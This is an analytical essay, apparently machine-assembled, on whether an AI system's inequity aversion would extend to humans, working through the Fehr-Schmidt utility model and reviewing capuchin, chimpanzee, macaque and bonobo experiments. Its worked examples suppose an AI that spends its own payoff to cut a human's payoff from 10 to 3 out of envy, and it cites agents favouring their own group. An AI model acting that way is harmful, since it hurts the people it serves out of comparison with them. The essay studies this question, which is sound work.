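# Whether inequity aversion in advanced AI would extend to humans or only to other AI systems

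## What inequity aversion is, and what it would mean for it to cover humans

Inequity aversion is the willingness to give something up rather than accept an unequal outcome. Disadvantageous inequity aversion is an objection to getting less than another, as when a worker turns down a paid job because a colleague gets twice as much for the same hours. Advantageous inequity aversion is an objection to getting more, as when a worker gives up part of a bonus because a colleague got none. Economic models call these envy and guilt, but use the words only for the weight an agent gives to each kind of inequality, so an agent can have both without feeling anything.

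Both objections depend on a comparison with someone else, and people compare themselves with only some others. The worker may watch the colleague at the next desk closely but never think of the firm's owner or of someone in the same trade abroad. An agent's reference group is the set of others whose payoffs it compares with its own. For an advanced AI system, the candidates are humans and peer systems, meaning other AI systems. A system could be scrupulously fair to its peers but indifferent to how much less or more the humans around it get.

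The question arises because of how developers build and use these systems. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of the values it intends for its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, since human text plays so large a part in its training. Those concepts presumably include ideas about fair shares. But Anthropic also trains Claude to help people, which makes humans the ones it serves and not obviously its fellow recipients, and Claude increasingly works with other AI models inside larger systems. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) has already found that language-model agents given arbitrary group labels favoured their own group once they had watched its members favour each other.

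### The formula and the set it leaves open

The standard mathematical form dates from 1999, when the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed this function for a party i among n parties:

$$U_i(x) = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_j - x_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_i - x_j,\,0)$$

Here $x$ is the list of everybody's payoffs, $x_i$ is party i's own payoff, and $x_j$ is the payoff of another party j. $U_i(x)$ is how much the whole outcome is worth to i. The first sum adds up the amounts by which others are ahead of i, and the coefficient $\alpha_i$ (envy) sets how much that total lowers $U_i(x)$. The second sum adds up the amounts by which i is ahead of others, and $\beta_i$ (guilt) sets how much that total lowers $U_i(x)$. The "max" makes each gap count in only one sum. Dividing by n − 1, the number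 of others, keeps the total weight of inequality the same regardless of group size.

Fehr and Schmidt also assume that guilt lies between 0 and 1 and never exceeds envy. An agent with guilt of 1 would throw away a unit just to shorten its lead, which they think implausible. Envy has no upper limit. An agent with envy of 4 would give up 1 unit to reduce the payoff of someone ahead of it by 1.25.

Those limits are assumptions about people, and values outside them describe other preferences. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) point out in *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* that positive envy with negative guilt describes spite, and that negative envy with zero guilt describes altruism. Their averages for people are 0.43 for envy and 0.29 for guilt. An AI system need not place more weight on envy than on guilt, as people do on average. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*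 (2025) puts the language model Gemma at about 0.45 for envy and 0.54 for guilt.

Both sums run over "all j other than i", but the formula doesn't specify who those others are. In a laboratory, Fehr and Schmidt take them to be the other players, which is reasonable for anonymous strangers who enter as equals and get their roles by lot. Outside the laboratory, they treat who belongs to the reference group as an empirical question, and expect the answer to depend on social context, closeness and the prominence of particular people. They cite Bewley's finding that workers in firms without a union compare themselves only with their own firm and their coworkers. Unions look at other firms and even other sectors when they bargain, so workers in the same job can have different reference groups.

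Seven years later, in their survey *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, Fehr and Schmidt (2006) call the choice of reference group "an important unsolved problem" and tentatively suggest that another party probably counts if it can visibly affect one's own payoff. By that standard, an AI system's reference group would include the people who set its tasks and resources and a peer system that competes with it, but not a stranger who is only affected by the results of its work.

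### One AI system, one peer and one human

For example, an AI system A with envy 0.8 and guilt 0.6 might have to choose between two outcomes that also affect a peer system B and a human H. The payoffs to A, B and H, in that order, are (8, 8, 2) in one outcome and (7, 7, 7) in the other. The units can be anything that all three want more of, such as points or money.

If A's reference group includes only B, A counts no inequality in the first outcome, so A values it at 8, values the second at 7, and chooses the first. If the group also includes the human, A counts its lead of 6 over H in the first outcome. The guilt term then subtracts 0.6 × 6 / 2 = 1.8, which lowers that outcome's value to 6.2, so A gives up one unit and chooses (7, 7, 7).

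Membership can also come in degrees. If H has weight w and B has weight 1 − w, the first outcome is worth 8 − 3.6w, which falls below 7 when w exceeds about 0.28.

An observer can't learn any of this from how A treats B, because A and B get the same as each other in both outcomes. If A and B divide a sum between themselves with no human involved, a version of A that counts only AI systems and a version that counts everyone make the same choices, because the function then contains only the comparison between A and B. So no amount of evidence that AI systems share fairly with one another can distinguish the two versions.

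Being included in an AI's reference group can also leave humans worse off. Suppose A now chooses between payoffs to A, B and H of (4, 4, 10) and (3, 3, 3). With only B in its reference group, A chooses the first, because it gets 4 rather than 3, and the human keeps 10. With both B and H in the group, the envy term subtracts 0.8 × 6 / 2 = 2.4 from A's utility for the first outcome, leaving 1.6. The second is still worth 3, so A gives up one unit of its own payoff to reduce the human's from 10 to 3.

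So covering humans can mean guilt toward them, envy toward them, or both, and the two have opposite consequences for the human. Envy is plausible. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's rights, compensation and consent differ from an employee's. A system that compared itself with humans and treated such differences as payoffs would be behind on all three.

In the second choice, A begins to lower the human's payoff once w passes about 0.21, whereas in the first it begins to help only once w passes 0.28. With a weight of 0.25, A therefore leaves the human at 2 when the human is behind but lowers the human's payoff from 10 when the human is ahead. A can have such a weight without being prejudiced against humans. Suppose A counts every party equally but has three peers instead of one, all with the same payoffs as B. The human is now one of four others and has a weight of exactly 0.25.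 The outcome that leaves the human at 2 is worth 7.1 to A, compared with 7 for equality. As the number of peer systems grows, the weight on a single human shrinks, even if A counts every party equally.

Being counted therefore does not guarantee being helped, and experiments on people bear this out. Güth and van Damme ran a bargaining game with a third player who could only collect whatever the others assigned. Proposers gave that player little or nothing, and no responder clearly turned an offer down on the third player's behalf. Fehr and Schmidt show that even players who did count the third player would act this way, because when a fixed sum is at stake, a proposer with guilt below two thirds still gains by keeping more. A, with guilt of 0.6, would leave a human in the third player's position with nothing. A helped in the first example because A and B gave up only one unit each, while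 the human gained five.

### Impartiality and deference

An AI system can treat humans well without comparing itself with them, for example by being fair between them. Suppose a system divides 10 units between two people and gets nothing itself. Under the Fehr-Schmidt function, it has no reason to prefer a 5-5 split to a 9-1 split, because the gaps between its payoff and theirs add up to 10 either way. A system that still chooses the even split is being impartial between the two people, regardless of its own payoff. Fehr and Schmidt call their version of inequity aversion "self-centered" because it covers only inequality between oneself and others.

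People seem to have some of this impartiality, though self-comparison could also explain some of the evidence. In the third-party punishment game, one player decides how much of a sum to give to a second, who has nothing. An onlooker holds half that sum and can pay to punish the divider, and each unit the onlooker spends costs the divider three. About 60 percent of onlookers punished, and Fehr and Schmidt infer that many people care about inequality among others. But an onlooker with A's coefficients would punish a divider who kept everything, even if the onlooker cared only about how their own payoff compared with each of the others'. Each unit spent narrows the divider's lead over the onlooker by 2, which is worth 0.8 to the onlooker, and narrows the onlooker's lead over the second player by 1, which is worth another 0.3. The total benefit of 1.1 exceeds the 1 unit spent.

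*Outraged AI* (2025) reports that four language models, including GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, paid to punish unfair splits more often than people did.

The models' punishment jumped as soon as the split moved from 15:15 to 16:14 and then stayed high, and the cost of punishing deterred them less than it deterred people. The paper describes them as strict enforcers of fairness norms. A system could enforce such a norm among humans without ever comparing a human's payoff with its own.

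An AI could also treat humans well out of deference, by following a rule to serve them or be generous to them whatever anybody else has. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* commits the company to optimising its models' responses for the benefit of users. OpenAI wants the models to follow a chain of command rather than pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. The chain consists of the Model Spec (OpenAI's document on how models should behave) and instructions from the company, developers and users. A model that follows it well may leave humans better off in every exchange without comparing what they have with what others have.

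Deference and guilt lead to similar choices when the human is behind, but to different choices when the human is ahead. The table adds a third choice, in which A can give up one unit to raise a human's payoff from 10 to 16. Payoffs are again in the order A, B, human.

| How A decides | (8, 8, 2) or (7, 7, 7) | (4, 4, 10) or (3, 3, 3) | (4, 4, 10) or (3, 3, 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares with B only | (8, 8, 2) | (4, 4, 10) | (4, 4, 10) |
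| Compares with B and H, envy 0.8 and guilt 0.6 | (7, 7, 7) | (3, 3, 3) | (4, 4, 10) |
| Compares with B and H, guilt 0.6 only | (7, 7, 7) | (4, 4, 10) | (4, 4, 10) |
| Compares with B and H, envy 0.8 only | (8, 8, 2) | (3, 3, 3) | (4, 4, 10) |
| Gives the human as much as possible | (7, 7, 7) | (4, 4, 10) | (3, 3, 16) |

### The ultimatum game and the dictator game

Much of the evidence on people and on language models comes from two games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but Fehr and Schmidt report that responders reject offers below 20 percent of the sum 40 to 60 percent of the time.

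Rejecting an offer in the ultimatum game can show envy. If the sum is 1, the responder's share is s and the responder's envy is α, accepting an offer below half is worth s − α(1 − 2s) and rejecting it is worth 0, so the responder rejects any share below α / (1 + 2α). With A's envy of 0.8, that threshold is about 0.31. We can learn little about guilt from the game, because a responder with guilt below 1 accepts every offer of half or more, and a proposer may make a generous offer only for fear of rejection.

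The dictator game removes that fear because one player decides the split and the other has no say. The dictator starts out ahead, so a gift can show guilt but not envy. Under the formula, a dictator who gives away a share s gets a value of (1 − s) − β(1 − 2s). This rises with s only if β, the weight on guilt, exceeds 0.5, so the dictator should give either half or nothing. Many people give something in between, and Fehr and Schmidt concede that their linear version of guilt is too simple here.

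An ordinary dictator game thus shows at most whether a player's guilt is above or below 0.5. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010) measured guilt more precisely with a modified version in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*. Dictators chose between £20 for themselves with nothing for the other player, and the same amount for both players, which ranged from £0 to £20 in £1 steps. A player with guilt of 0.6 should switch to the equal option at £8 each, because the £20 lead reduces the value of the unequal option by £12, from £20 to £8.

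In a two-player game, a player can compare itself only with its partner, so an experimenter who wants to learn about the reference group has to vary the partner. An AI system that rejects low offers from humans as well as from peer systems may be extending envy to humans. One that gives humans half in a dictator game may be extending guilt to them, or following a rule to share. Giving more than half is evidence against inequity aversion, since the Fehr-Schmidt function never favours giving so much that the giver ends up with less than the recipient.

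People also reject low offers because of what they think the proposer intended. Fehr and Schmidt describe an experiment in which proposers offered 2 units out of 10. Responders rejected that offer 45 percent of the time when the proposer could have offered 5, and 9 percent of the time when the only alternative was to offer nothing. The payoffs were the same in both cases, so much of what looks like envy was a response to the proposer's intentions. Blanco and colleagues had the same 72 people play four games, and used two of them to estimate each person's coefficients for envy and guilt. The coefficients predicted the group's overall behaviour in the other two games reasonably well, but often failed to predict what a given person would do.

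## Capuchin monkeys and unequal pay: the 2003 experiment and its replications

The best-known evidence that inequity aversion is older than our species comes from brown capuchins, South American monkeys that share food and hunt in groups. Researchers have argued since 2003 about whether capuchins turn down food because a neighbour got something better. If they do, comparing oneself with others requires neither language nor taught norms, and evolution may explain whom an animal compares itself with. If they refuse the food for some other reason, their refusals are not evidence about whom they compare themselves with.

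### Five monkeys, cucumber and grapes

Brosnan and de Waal (2003), in *Monkeys reject unequal pay*, put two capuchins from the same social group in adjoining compartments, separated by mesh so that each could see what the other did and received. The experimenter gave a monkey a small granite rock as a token, then held out an open hand. If the monkey returned the token within 60 seconds, the experimenter gave it food from a transparent bowl, either a quarter of a slice of cucumber or a grape. All the monkeys ate cucumber readily when nothing else was on offer, but chose grapes over it at least nine times in ten. The test subject's partner always went first, and the two alternated until each had had 25 turns.

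Five males and five females began the experiment. Only the females behaved differently when the partner got grapes, so the published results cover five females. Each went through four conditions, twice each and on separate days. The subject always had to exchange a token for cucumber, and only the other compartment changed:

- Equality: the partner also exchanged a token for cucumber.
- Inequality: the partner exchanged a token for a grape.
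- Effort control: the partner got a grape without having to exchange anything.
- Food control: there was no partner, and the experimenter put a grape where the partner usually sat, so that grapes piled up there turn by turn.

In 45 percent of refusals, the monkey kept the token or threw it away, and in the rest it did not take the cucumber or did not eat it. Both kinds of refusal were unusual. In two years of bartering, these monkeys had failed to return a token in fewer than 5 percent of trials.

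Emory University, where the experiment took place, reported that the monkeys completed 95 percent of exchanges in the equality condition (Emory University, 2003). They refused far more often when their partner got grapes, and most often when the partner got grapes for nothing. Brosnan and de Waal concluded that the monkeys compared their rewards with their partner's.

The food control is a problem for that conclusion. As Fletcher (2008) recounts in *Attending to the Outcome of Others*, the psychologist Clive Wynne pointed out that the monkeys refused on 43 percent of trials in the inequality condition and on 49 percent in the food control, where the next compartment was empty and there was no inequality to object to.

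In their reply, Brosnan and de Waal relied on how refusals changed during a session. Refusals rose from trial to trial when a partner was getting the grapes, and fell in the food control, when the grapes were present but no partner received them. A comparison of the regression slopes gave F(2,69) = 28.71, with p below 0.001. The 69 degrees of freedom match three lines fitted to 25 trial averages each (75 − 6), so the test seems to show that the trends were steady across trials. It can't show that they would appear in other monkeys, because there were only five in the study. The subject was also alone in the food control, unlike in the other conditions, and being alone can make capuchins uneasy.

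Comparing the inequality condition with the equality condition doesn't settle the matter either, because they differed both in whether a partner got grapes and in whether grapes were visible. Oberliessen and Kalenscher (2019), in *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals*, repeat a defence by van Wolkenten and colleagues that the grapes were equally visible in both conditions. But according to the 2003 paper, grapes were visible in every condition except equality.

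### What a refusal could achieve

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich raised a different objection: refusing made the outcome less equal. Unlike a proposer in the ultimatum game, the partner kept its reward when the subject refused. Suppose the cucumber is worth c to the subject, the grape is worth g, and the subject's envy is α. The Fehr-Schmidt value of accepting, minus the value of refusing, is

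$$[c - \alpha(g - c)] - [0 - \alpha g] = c(1 + \alpha)$$

This is positive for any amount of envy. An agent that follows the function never refuses the cucumber, and the more envious it is, the more it gains by accepting.

Brosnan and de Waal granted that the monkeys could not change the division. They wanted to know whether capuchins would react to inequality at all, as a possible precursor of what people do. Ten years later, their paper *Evolution of responses to (un)fairness* added that people also refuse when refusing hurts only themselves. In the impunity game, a responder who turns down an offer gets nothing, but the proposer keeps their share. People still refuse about half as often as in the ultimatum game. Outside the laboratory, an animal's protest might win it a larger share or end with it leaving for a better partner.

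If the capuchins were comparing themselves with their partners, their refusals were a protest. The monkeys were willing to give up food, but researchers can't use the refusals to estimate a monkey's envy in the Fehr-Schmidt sense.

### The cooperation hypothesis

Brosnan and de Waal trace the protest to the benefits of cooperating with non-relatives. Natural selection works on relative success, so an animal that gains from a joint effort can still lose out if its partner regularly gains more. An animal that notices this can stop cooperating and look for another partner. Even one picked at random will probably be fairer than one who takes nearly everything. Brosnan and de Waal expect advantageous inequity aversion to be rarer, because an animal must give up a good reward now to keep a partner content later. Chimpanzees are the only non-human animals they credit with it.

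The hypothesis predicts that species whose members often cooperate with non-relatives will protest unequal rewards, and that other species won't. Brosnan (2023) argues in *A comparative perspective on the human sense of justice* that the evidence from primates fits this prediction. Capuchins, chimpanzees and several macaque species have refused unequal rewards in at least some experiments. Orangutans and gorillas have not, nor have squirrel monkeys in tests of pairs. Squirrel monkeys belong to the same family as capuchins, live in some of the same forests and form even larger groups, so neither ancestry nor group living would explain why the two respond differently.

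One of the hypothesis's predictions has also failed. Brosnan expected species in which both parents raise the young, such as marmosets and owl monkeys, to protest because those parents cooperate closely, but in most tests they didn't. Brosnan's explanation is that a parent who can't raise offspring alone has too much to lose by falling out with its mate over unequal rewards. In support, Brosnan cites a study in which males tested alongside their mates reacted more strongly to unequal treatment when no offspring were present.

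If this account is right, an animal's reference group consists of the partners it works with and could leave. Species matters only because the available partners usually belong to the same one. Relatives and co-parents may fall outside the group even though they are the same species. By the same reasoning, whether an AI system's inequity aversion extended to humans would depend on whether it worked with them and had other partners available, not on how much they resembled it. But this argument holds only if the refusals are a reaction to the partner.

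### Failures to replicate, with and without a task

Three studies failed to replicate the 2003 result in 2006. Roma and colleagues gave one capuchin grapes or cucumber while a second always got cucumber. According to Oberliessen and Kalenscher, the second monkey's refusals did not depend on what the first one got. Monkeys refused cucumber more often if they had grown used to getting grapes themselves, which Roma and colleagues attributed to frustration at a reward worse than an earlier one. Dubreuil and colleagues found no inequity aversion in six capuchins in Rome. Bräuer and colleagues tested chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and gorillas, and found the opposite pattern. According to Fletcher, the apes ignored fewer pieces of the poorer food, and stayed longer, when another ape was getting the better food.

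These results led to the disappointment hypothesis, now the main rival explanation. Under this hypothesis, an animal refuses a poor reward because it could see a better one, whatever its partner gets. The animal may be disappointed by the food itself. In another version, called social disappointment, it protests against a distributor who could have treated it better. Only tests in which a machine distributes the food can distinguish the two versions.

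Defenders of the 2003 result reply that the animals in all three studies got their food without having to work for it. Brosnan and colleagues later tested both conditions, with and without work, in the same experiments. The animals took part less often when they had to work for unequal rewards, but never refused when the experimenter handed them the food. Brosnan suggests that working side by side may trigger a sense of cooperation. A more ordinary explanation is that captive primates are used to being fed unequally, since rank affects who gets to the food.

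This is good evidence against the simplest food-disappointment explanation, because the better food was just as visible when there was no task. It's weaker evidence against other explanations. In almost half of the 2003 refusals, the monkey kept its token, which it couldn't do if it got its food without a task.

The reply also doesn't cover later failures to find inequity aversion. In 2007, Fontenot, Watson and colleagues found none with a token exchange, reported in *Effects of Food Preferences on Token Exchange and Behavioural Responses to Inequality*. In 2009, Bräuer and colleagues ran a token exchange with six chimpanzees, five bonobos and four orangutans and again found no reliable inequity aversion. Silberberg and colleagues got the same result that year in a token exchange with capuchins. In 2015, McAuliffe and colleagues had capuchins push one of two buttons to accept or reject a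 distribution of food for themselves and a partner. The capuchins rejected the distribution no more often when the partner would get the better food.

Brosnan and de Waal added in 2014 that animals respond to inequity almost exclusively when they sit close together, side by side. That would explain why Bräuer's apes and McAuliffe's capuchins didn't respond, but not why Silberberg's capuchins didn't, since they sat side by side and had a task. Sitting side by side is also not always necessary. Schweinfurth and Call (2021), in *Capuchins (Sapajus apella) and their aversion to inequity*, count three experiments in which capuchins faced each other and still showed inequity aversion.

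Schweinfurth and Call reviewed 17 capuchin studies, with a median of only eight monkeys per study. When a study used more than one task, they split it into separate datasets. Inequity aversion appeared in none of the five datasets where monkeys were given free food, five of the ten where they exchanged tokens, and four of the five where they pulled a bar or drawer.

The results also varied by laboratory. Two research centres in Atlanta, one of them the site of the 2003 experiment, reported positive results with token exchange, while the centre in Rome reported negative results in three kinds of task. Schweinfurth and Call asked the researchers how they kept their animals, and the clearest difference was food. Monkeys that could count on plenty to eat after a test tended to refuse, and monkeys on fixed mealtimes tended not to. Monkeys may refuse only when they are well fed. But Schweinfurth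 and Call found this pattern after the experiments were done, in a handful of laboratories, and nobody had varied the monkeys' feeding to test it. Even if feeding does matter, that wouldn't show that the monkeys objected to unequal pay, because being well fed would also make it easier to refuse out of disappointment.

The drawer tasks are better evidence in one respect, because the monkey chooses the division itself. Fletcher gave seven male capuchins a choice between two drawers. Both drawers gave the chooser one piece of food, but one gave the monkey opposite one piece and the other gave it three. The choosers picked the equal drawer more often than chance when a partner was present (p = 0.02) and chose at random when alone. Neither frustration nor disappointment explains this well, since the chooser's reward was the same either way and the same food was in view with and without a partner.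 The effect was small, though. Six of the seven tended to choose the equal drawer, but only one did so clearly when Fletcher analysed the monkeys separately. Choosing equality also didn't reduce the chooser's own food, so the experiment shows a preference for equality but not whether the monkeys would give up food for it.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

Many small studies point both ways, so counting positive and negative results settles little. For *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (2024), Ritov, Völter and colleagues asked the researchers behind 30 eligible publications for their trial-by-trial records. The final dataset combined 23 studies, with 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species. Brosnan and de Waal both shared data, and Brosnan commented on an earlier draft. Twenty of the studies used token exchange. In all of them the animal could accept or refuse,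 and the analysis includes only conditions in which it had to do something for its reward. This addresses the main objection that defenders of the 2003 finding raised to the failed replications of 2006.

Ritov and colleagues used logistic regression, which relates a yes-or-no outcome to the conditions of a trial:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + \beta x$$

Here p is the probability that the animal refuses, and p/(1 − p) is the odds of refusal. The variable x is 1 when the condition of interest is present and 0 when it is absent. The coefficient β is the change in the log odds when the condition is present, so the condition multiplies the odds by e^β. Ritov and colleagues let a and β vary between species, studies and individual animals, because gorillas may react differently from crows, and capuchins may react differently from one laboratory to another.

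They fitted three models:

| What raises refusals? | Coefficient (95% interval) | Odds multiplied by | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A partner gets better treatment | 0.257 (−0.029 to 0.543) | 1.29 (0.97 to 1.72) | 0.09 |
| A better reward is in sight | 0.513 (0.108 to 0.955) | 1.67 (1.11 to 2.60) | 0.03 |
| A partner gets better treatment, beyond the mere sight of a better reward | −0.001 (−0.392 to 0.347) | 1.00 (0.68 to 1.41) | 0.99 |

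If an animal refuses 20 percent of the time, its odds of refusing are 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 1.29 raises its refusal rate to about 24 percent, and multiplying by 1.67 raises it to about 29 percent.

Some of the apparent weak support for inequity aversion, a coefficient of 0.257, comes from an odd result in one gorilla study. The gorillas refused less than usual after the experimenter held up a better reward, which none of the hypotheses predicts. Without that condition, the coefficient falls to 0.23 and p rises to 0.12.

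More importantly, neither 0.257 nor 0.513 can show whether animals compare themselves with a partner. Whenever a partner gets a grape, the animal can also see a grape, so disappointment at not getting it could alone produce the 0.257. Comparison with a partner could alone produce the 0.513, because the trials with a better reward in sight include those in which a partner got it.

The third model removes this overlap by keeping only trials with a better reward in sight. It tests whether animals refuse more when a partner gets better treatment than when, for instance, the reward goes to an empty cage or the experimenter merely holds it up. The disappointment hypothesis predicts no difference, whereas animals that compare themselves with a partner should refuse more when the partner benefits. The odds of refusal did not change when a partner benefited.

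A positive result here would have been ambiguous, since seeing and hearing a partner eat a grape might make the grape harder to ignore. A null result is easier to interpret because it leaves no effect for social comparison to explain. The method can detect social comparison, since equivalent procedures have found such an effect in people, including children.

Still, the interval around that null result is wide, allowing for odds up to 41 percent higher when a partner benefits. For capuchins alone, based on 30 animals in three studies, the coefficient is 0.332, which multiplies the odds by 1.39, with an interval from 0.86 to 2.29. That range includes both no effect of social comparison and a doubling of the odds of refusal when a partner gets a grape. The data for chimpanzees are better, with 75 animals and a coefficient of −0.079, but the interval still reaches 1.89. The analysis therefore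 gives good reason to doubt that inequity aversion is common among cooperative animals, but weaker reason to deny that capuchins have it.

Ritov and colleagues registered the first model before collecting the data, but added the other two afterwards. In some of the trials where no partner benefited, the subject was alone. If being alone makes animals refuse more, including those trials would make the effect of comparison look smaller than it is.

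The analysis is also limited by the studies it covers. It excludes tasks like Fletcher's, in which the animal chooses between divisions, and the dog studies, which mostly count how often a dog obeys before it gives up and have often reported inequity aversion. Data from seven eligible publications were missing, although only one of the seven had a positive result. An effect confined to one species, sex or kind of relationship could also disappear in the average. Ritov and colleagues concede this, but note that the cooperation hypothesis predicts a pattern across cooperative species, and the species with earlier positive reports showed no significant effect as a group. They also object that the hypothesis has no stated threshold for how much cooperation is enough. Gorillas cooperate with non-relatives, yet supporters count gorillas' indifference to unequal rewards as a success for the hypothesis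 because gorillas cooperate less than chimpanzees.

### The case for inequity aversion since then

Nobody seems to have published a formal reply to the meta-analysis. The best recent case for the other side is in Brosnan's 2023 paper, which appeared a year before it. Brosnan argues mainly that refusals understate what animals notice. Counting refusals shows whether an animal is upset enough to give up food, and capuchins give up only food they don't value much. Children and dogs sometimes accept the smaller reward and show their displeasure in other ways. Brosnan therefore also wants to measure facial temperature, eye movements and stress hormones.

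The animals may well notice inequality, but an animal that never gives anything up in response to it isn't inequity-averse. The loss of a reward from refusing also can't explain the null result in the third model. An animal that refused lost the same poor reward whether the better one went to a partner or to nobody, so a large loss should have discouraged refusals in both cases.

Brosnan no longer relies on the most striking result from 2003, that capuchins refused much more often when their partner got grapes without working. Later experiments found that primates were no more likely to refuse when a partner did less work.

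Brosnan's evidence from joint work is harder to dismiss. Pairs of capuchins had to pull in a tray together, and sometimes one side held better food than the other. Nobody assigned the sides. Pairs that took turns at the better side succeeded almost three times as often as pairs in which one monkey kept it, even on trials with equal rewards. Unequal rewards by themselves did not affect how often pairs succeeded. The monkeys seem to have reacted to how a particular partner behaved over time, although Brosnan acknowledges that the result is only a correlation.

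Work published since the meta-analysis has not settled the dispute. Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025), in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, report new evidence of inequity aversion in apes. *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing* (2025) notes that experiments have consistently found that capuchins return the favour when a partner shares food, but that results on inequity aversion vary with seemingly minor details of procedure and housing.

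Capuchins may therefore keep track of what a partner does for them without comparing what each of them gets. Ritov, Jacobs and Engelmann (2025), in *Fairness expectations scaffolded the evolution of larger groups*, propose that expectations of this kind, tied to particular relationships, came first in our own lineage and later developed into expectations of fairness. A monkey in the 2003 experiment could have had such expectations of the human with the bowl, who was present in all four conditions, as well as of the neighboring monkey.

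## Apes and dogs: replacing the giver or the partner with an object

When an animal refuses a token exchange, it could be protesting against either the human who hands out the food or the neighbour who gets something better. To find out which, researchers have replaced the human with a machine, and the neighbour with an empty room or a cardboard box. If an animal refuses just as often when the better food goes into a box, its refusals don't depend on what a neighbour gets.

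### Chimpanzees with a human or a machine

In *Social disappointment explains chimpanzees' behaviour in the inequity aversion task*, Engelmann, Clift and colleagues (2017) tested nine chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo. Each chimpanzee sat at an apparatus holding two pieces of food, one of which it liked more than the other. When it pulled out a tool, one piece landed on a table behind a small window and the other fell into a hidden trap. Pushing the tool back in opened the window. If the chimpanzee kept or dropped the tool and did nothing more for 30 seconds, this counted as a refusal and it got no food.

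The subject always got the poorer piece of food, while a partner at an identical apparatus next door went first and always got the better one. A human placed the food for some of the chimpanzees, and for the others it dropped automatically while the experimenter stayed outside the room. Each chimpanzee had two sessions with a partner and two without. In the sessions without a partner, the better piece still landed on the table next door, where nobody could eat it.

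Each explanation of the capuchins' refusals predicts a different pattern across the four conditions of this two-by-two design. An animal that compares its food with a partner's should refuse more when a partner is present, whether a human or a machine distributes the food. An animal disappointed by the food itself should refuse equally often in all four conditions, because the better piece is always in view. An animal disappointed in the distributor should refuse more when a human distributes the food, whether or not a partner is present.

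Two other teams have since used the same design. Titchener, Thiriau and colleagues (2023) tested long-tailed macaques in *Social disappointment and partner presence affect long-tailed macaque refusal behaviour*, and Radovanović and colleagues tested bonobos. The table compares all three species' refusals with the predictions. The macaque figures are the median share of food the monkeys refused in a session.

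| | Human, partner | Human, no partner | Machine, partner | Machine, no partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion predicts | high | low | high | low |
| Disappointment at the food predicts | same | same | same | same |
| Social disappointment predicts | high | high | low | low |
| Chimpanzees | high | highest | near zero | near zero |
| Long-tailed macaques | 16.7% | 25% | 0% | 4.2% |
| Bonobos | low | low | highest | low |

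The chimpanzees refused food on 26.1 percent of trials when a human placed it and on 2.4 percent when the machine did. When the human placed the food, they refused more often if the next room was empty than if a partner sat there eating the better food (p < 0.001). When the machine placed it, the partner's presence made no significant difference (p = 0.84).

The effect of the partner is the stronger evidence against inequity aversion, because the same chimpanzees were tested with and without one. They refused less when the human favoured a partner, which also counts against the idea that chimpanzees mind inequality only when a human causes it. That idea would otherwise be plausible, because people object more to an unequal split when someone chose it over a fairer one.

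The evidence for a difference between human and machine is weaker, because no chimpanzee experienced both. The nine animals were split into two groups, so one group had at most four, and a few stubborn individuals could account for much of the difference. The experiment also had no condition in which the partner got the same poor food as the subject.

Even if the difference is real, disappointment may not explain it. The chimpanzees may have been trying to get better food out of the human, which would be pointless with a machine. Engelmann and colleagues reply that the chimpanzees hardly ever begged, and that they threw the tool out of the room on fewer than 2 percent of trials. Mostly they dropped it and sat in a corner. But they could also have been holding out for better food by sitting there. Under either explanation, the chimpanzees were reacting to the human and not to their neighbour.

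The chimpanzees' use of a second apparatus fits neither reading well. It offered the same poor food, supplied by a different person, so a chimpanzee could refuse the first offer and still eat. Neither the distributor nor the partner had a detectable effect on how often the chimpanzees used this apparatus (p = 0.26). Those that refused the human's offer went without the food instead of getting it there.

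In a statement from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, Engelmann concluded that chimpanzees compare how someone treats them with how that individual could treat them, but do not compare their payoffs with those of others. The claim about payoffs goes a little further than the data. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that the chimpanzees refused less beside a partner because seeing another animal eat triggers competition for food and weakens self-control. If so, competition could hide an objection to inequality by reducing the refusals that inequality would otherwise cause. To separate the two effects, an experimenter needs a condition in which the partner eats the same poor food as the subject.

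### Macaques and the missing condition

Titchener and colleagues added that condition. Their twelve macaques pulled a lever, and a small conveyor belt brought them food. A human put the food on the belt for seven of the monkeys, and a rotating dispenser did so for the other five.

In the original four conditions, the macaques behaved much like the chimpanzees. A human distributor multiplied the odds of refusal by about 13 (interval about 4 to 67). A partner's presence had no reliable effect (p = 0.23), and the medians suggest that it lowered refusals if it did anything. The monkeys also pulled the lever sooner when a partner was present, after a median of 2.3 seconds rather than the 3.4 seconds they took alone. This supports the idea that a feeding neighbour makes an animal keener to eat.

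In the added condition, the partner got the same poor food as the subject while the better food stayed in view. The monkeys hardly ever refused, whether a human or the dispenser supplied the food. Inequity aversion predicts this, since both monkeys got the same food. Social disappointment predicts that the monkeys would still refuse food from the human, who could have given them something better.

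Titchener and colleagues suggest how the result could fit with social disappointment. In the added condition the human never reached for the better food, so the monkeys may not have thought of it as available. The sessions without a partner support this explanation. The monkeys refused a quarter of their own food after watching the human put the better food on a belt that led to an empty compartment, even though no partner was there to receive it.

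The evidence is still thin. Only ten of the twelve monkeys remained for the added condition, which always came last. The order of the other sessions mattered almost as much as the distributor did. Monkeys that started with a partner refused a median of 16.7 percent of their food, while those that started alone refused none. Titchener and colleagues conclude that disappointment in the human and competition for food together explain the refusals best, but they don't claim that either is enough alone.

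### Bonobos

The best recent evidence on the other side comes from Radovanović and colleagues, who tested six bonobos at Leipzig Zoo in two experiments. In the first, a token exchange, the subject always got carrot or apple, and its partner got either the same food or a grape. Both foods were in open buckets throughout, so the better food was just as visible when the partner didn't get it as when it did.

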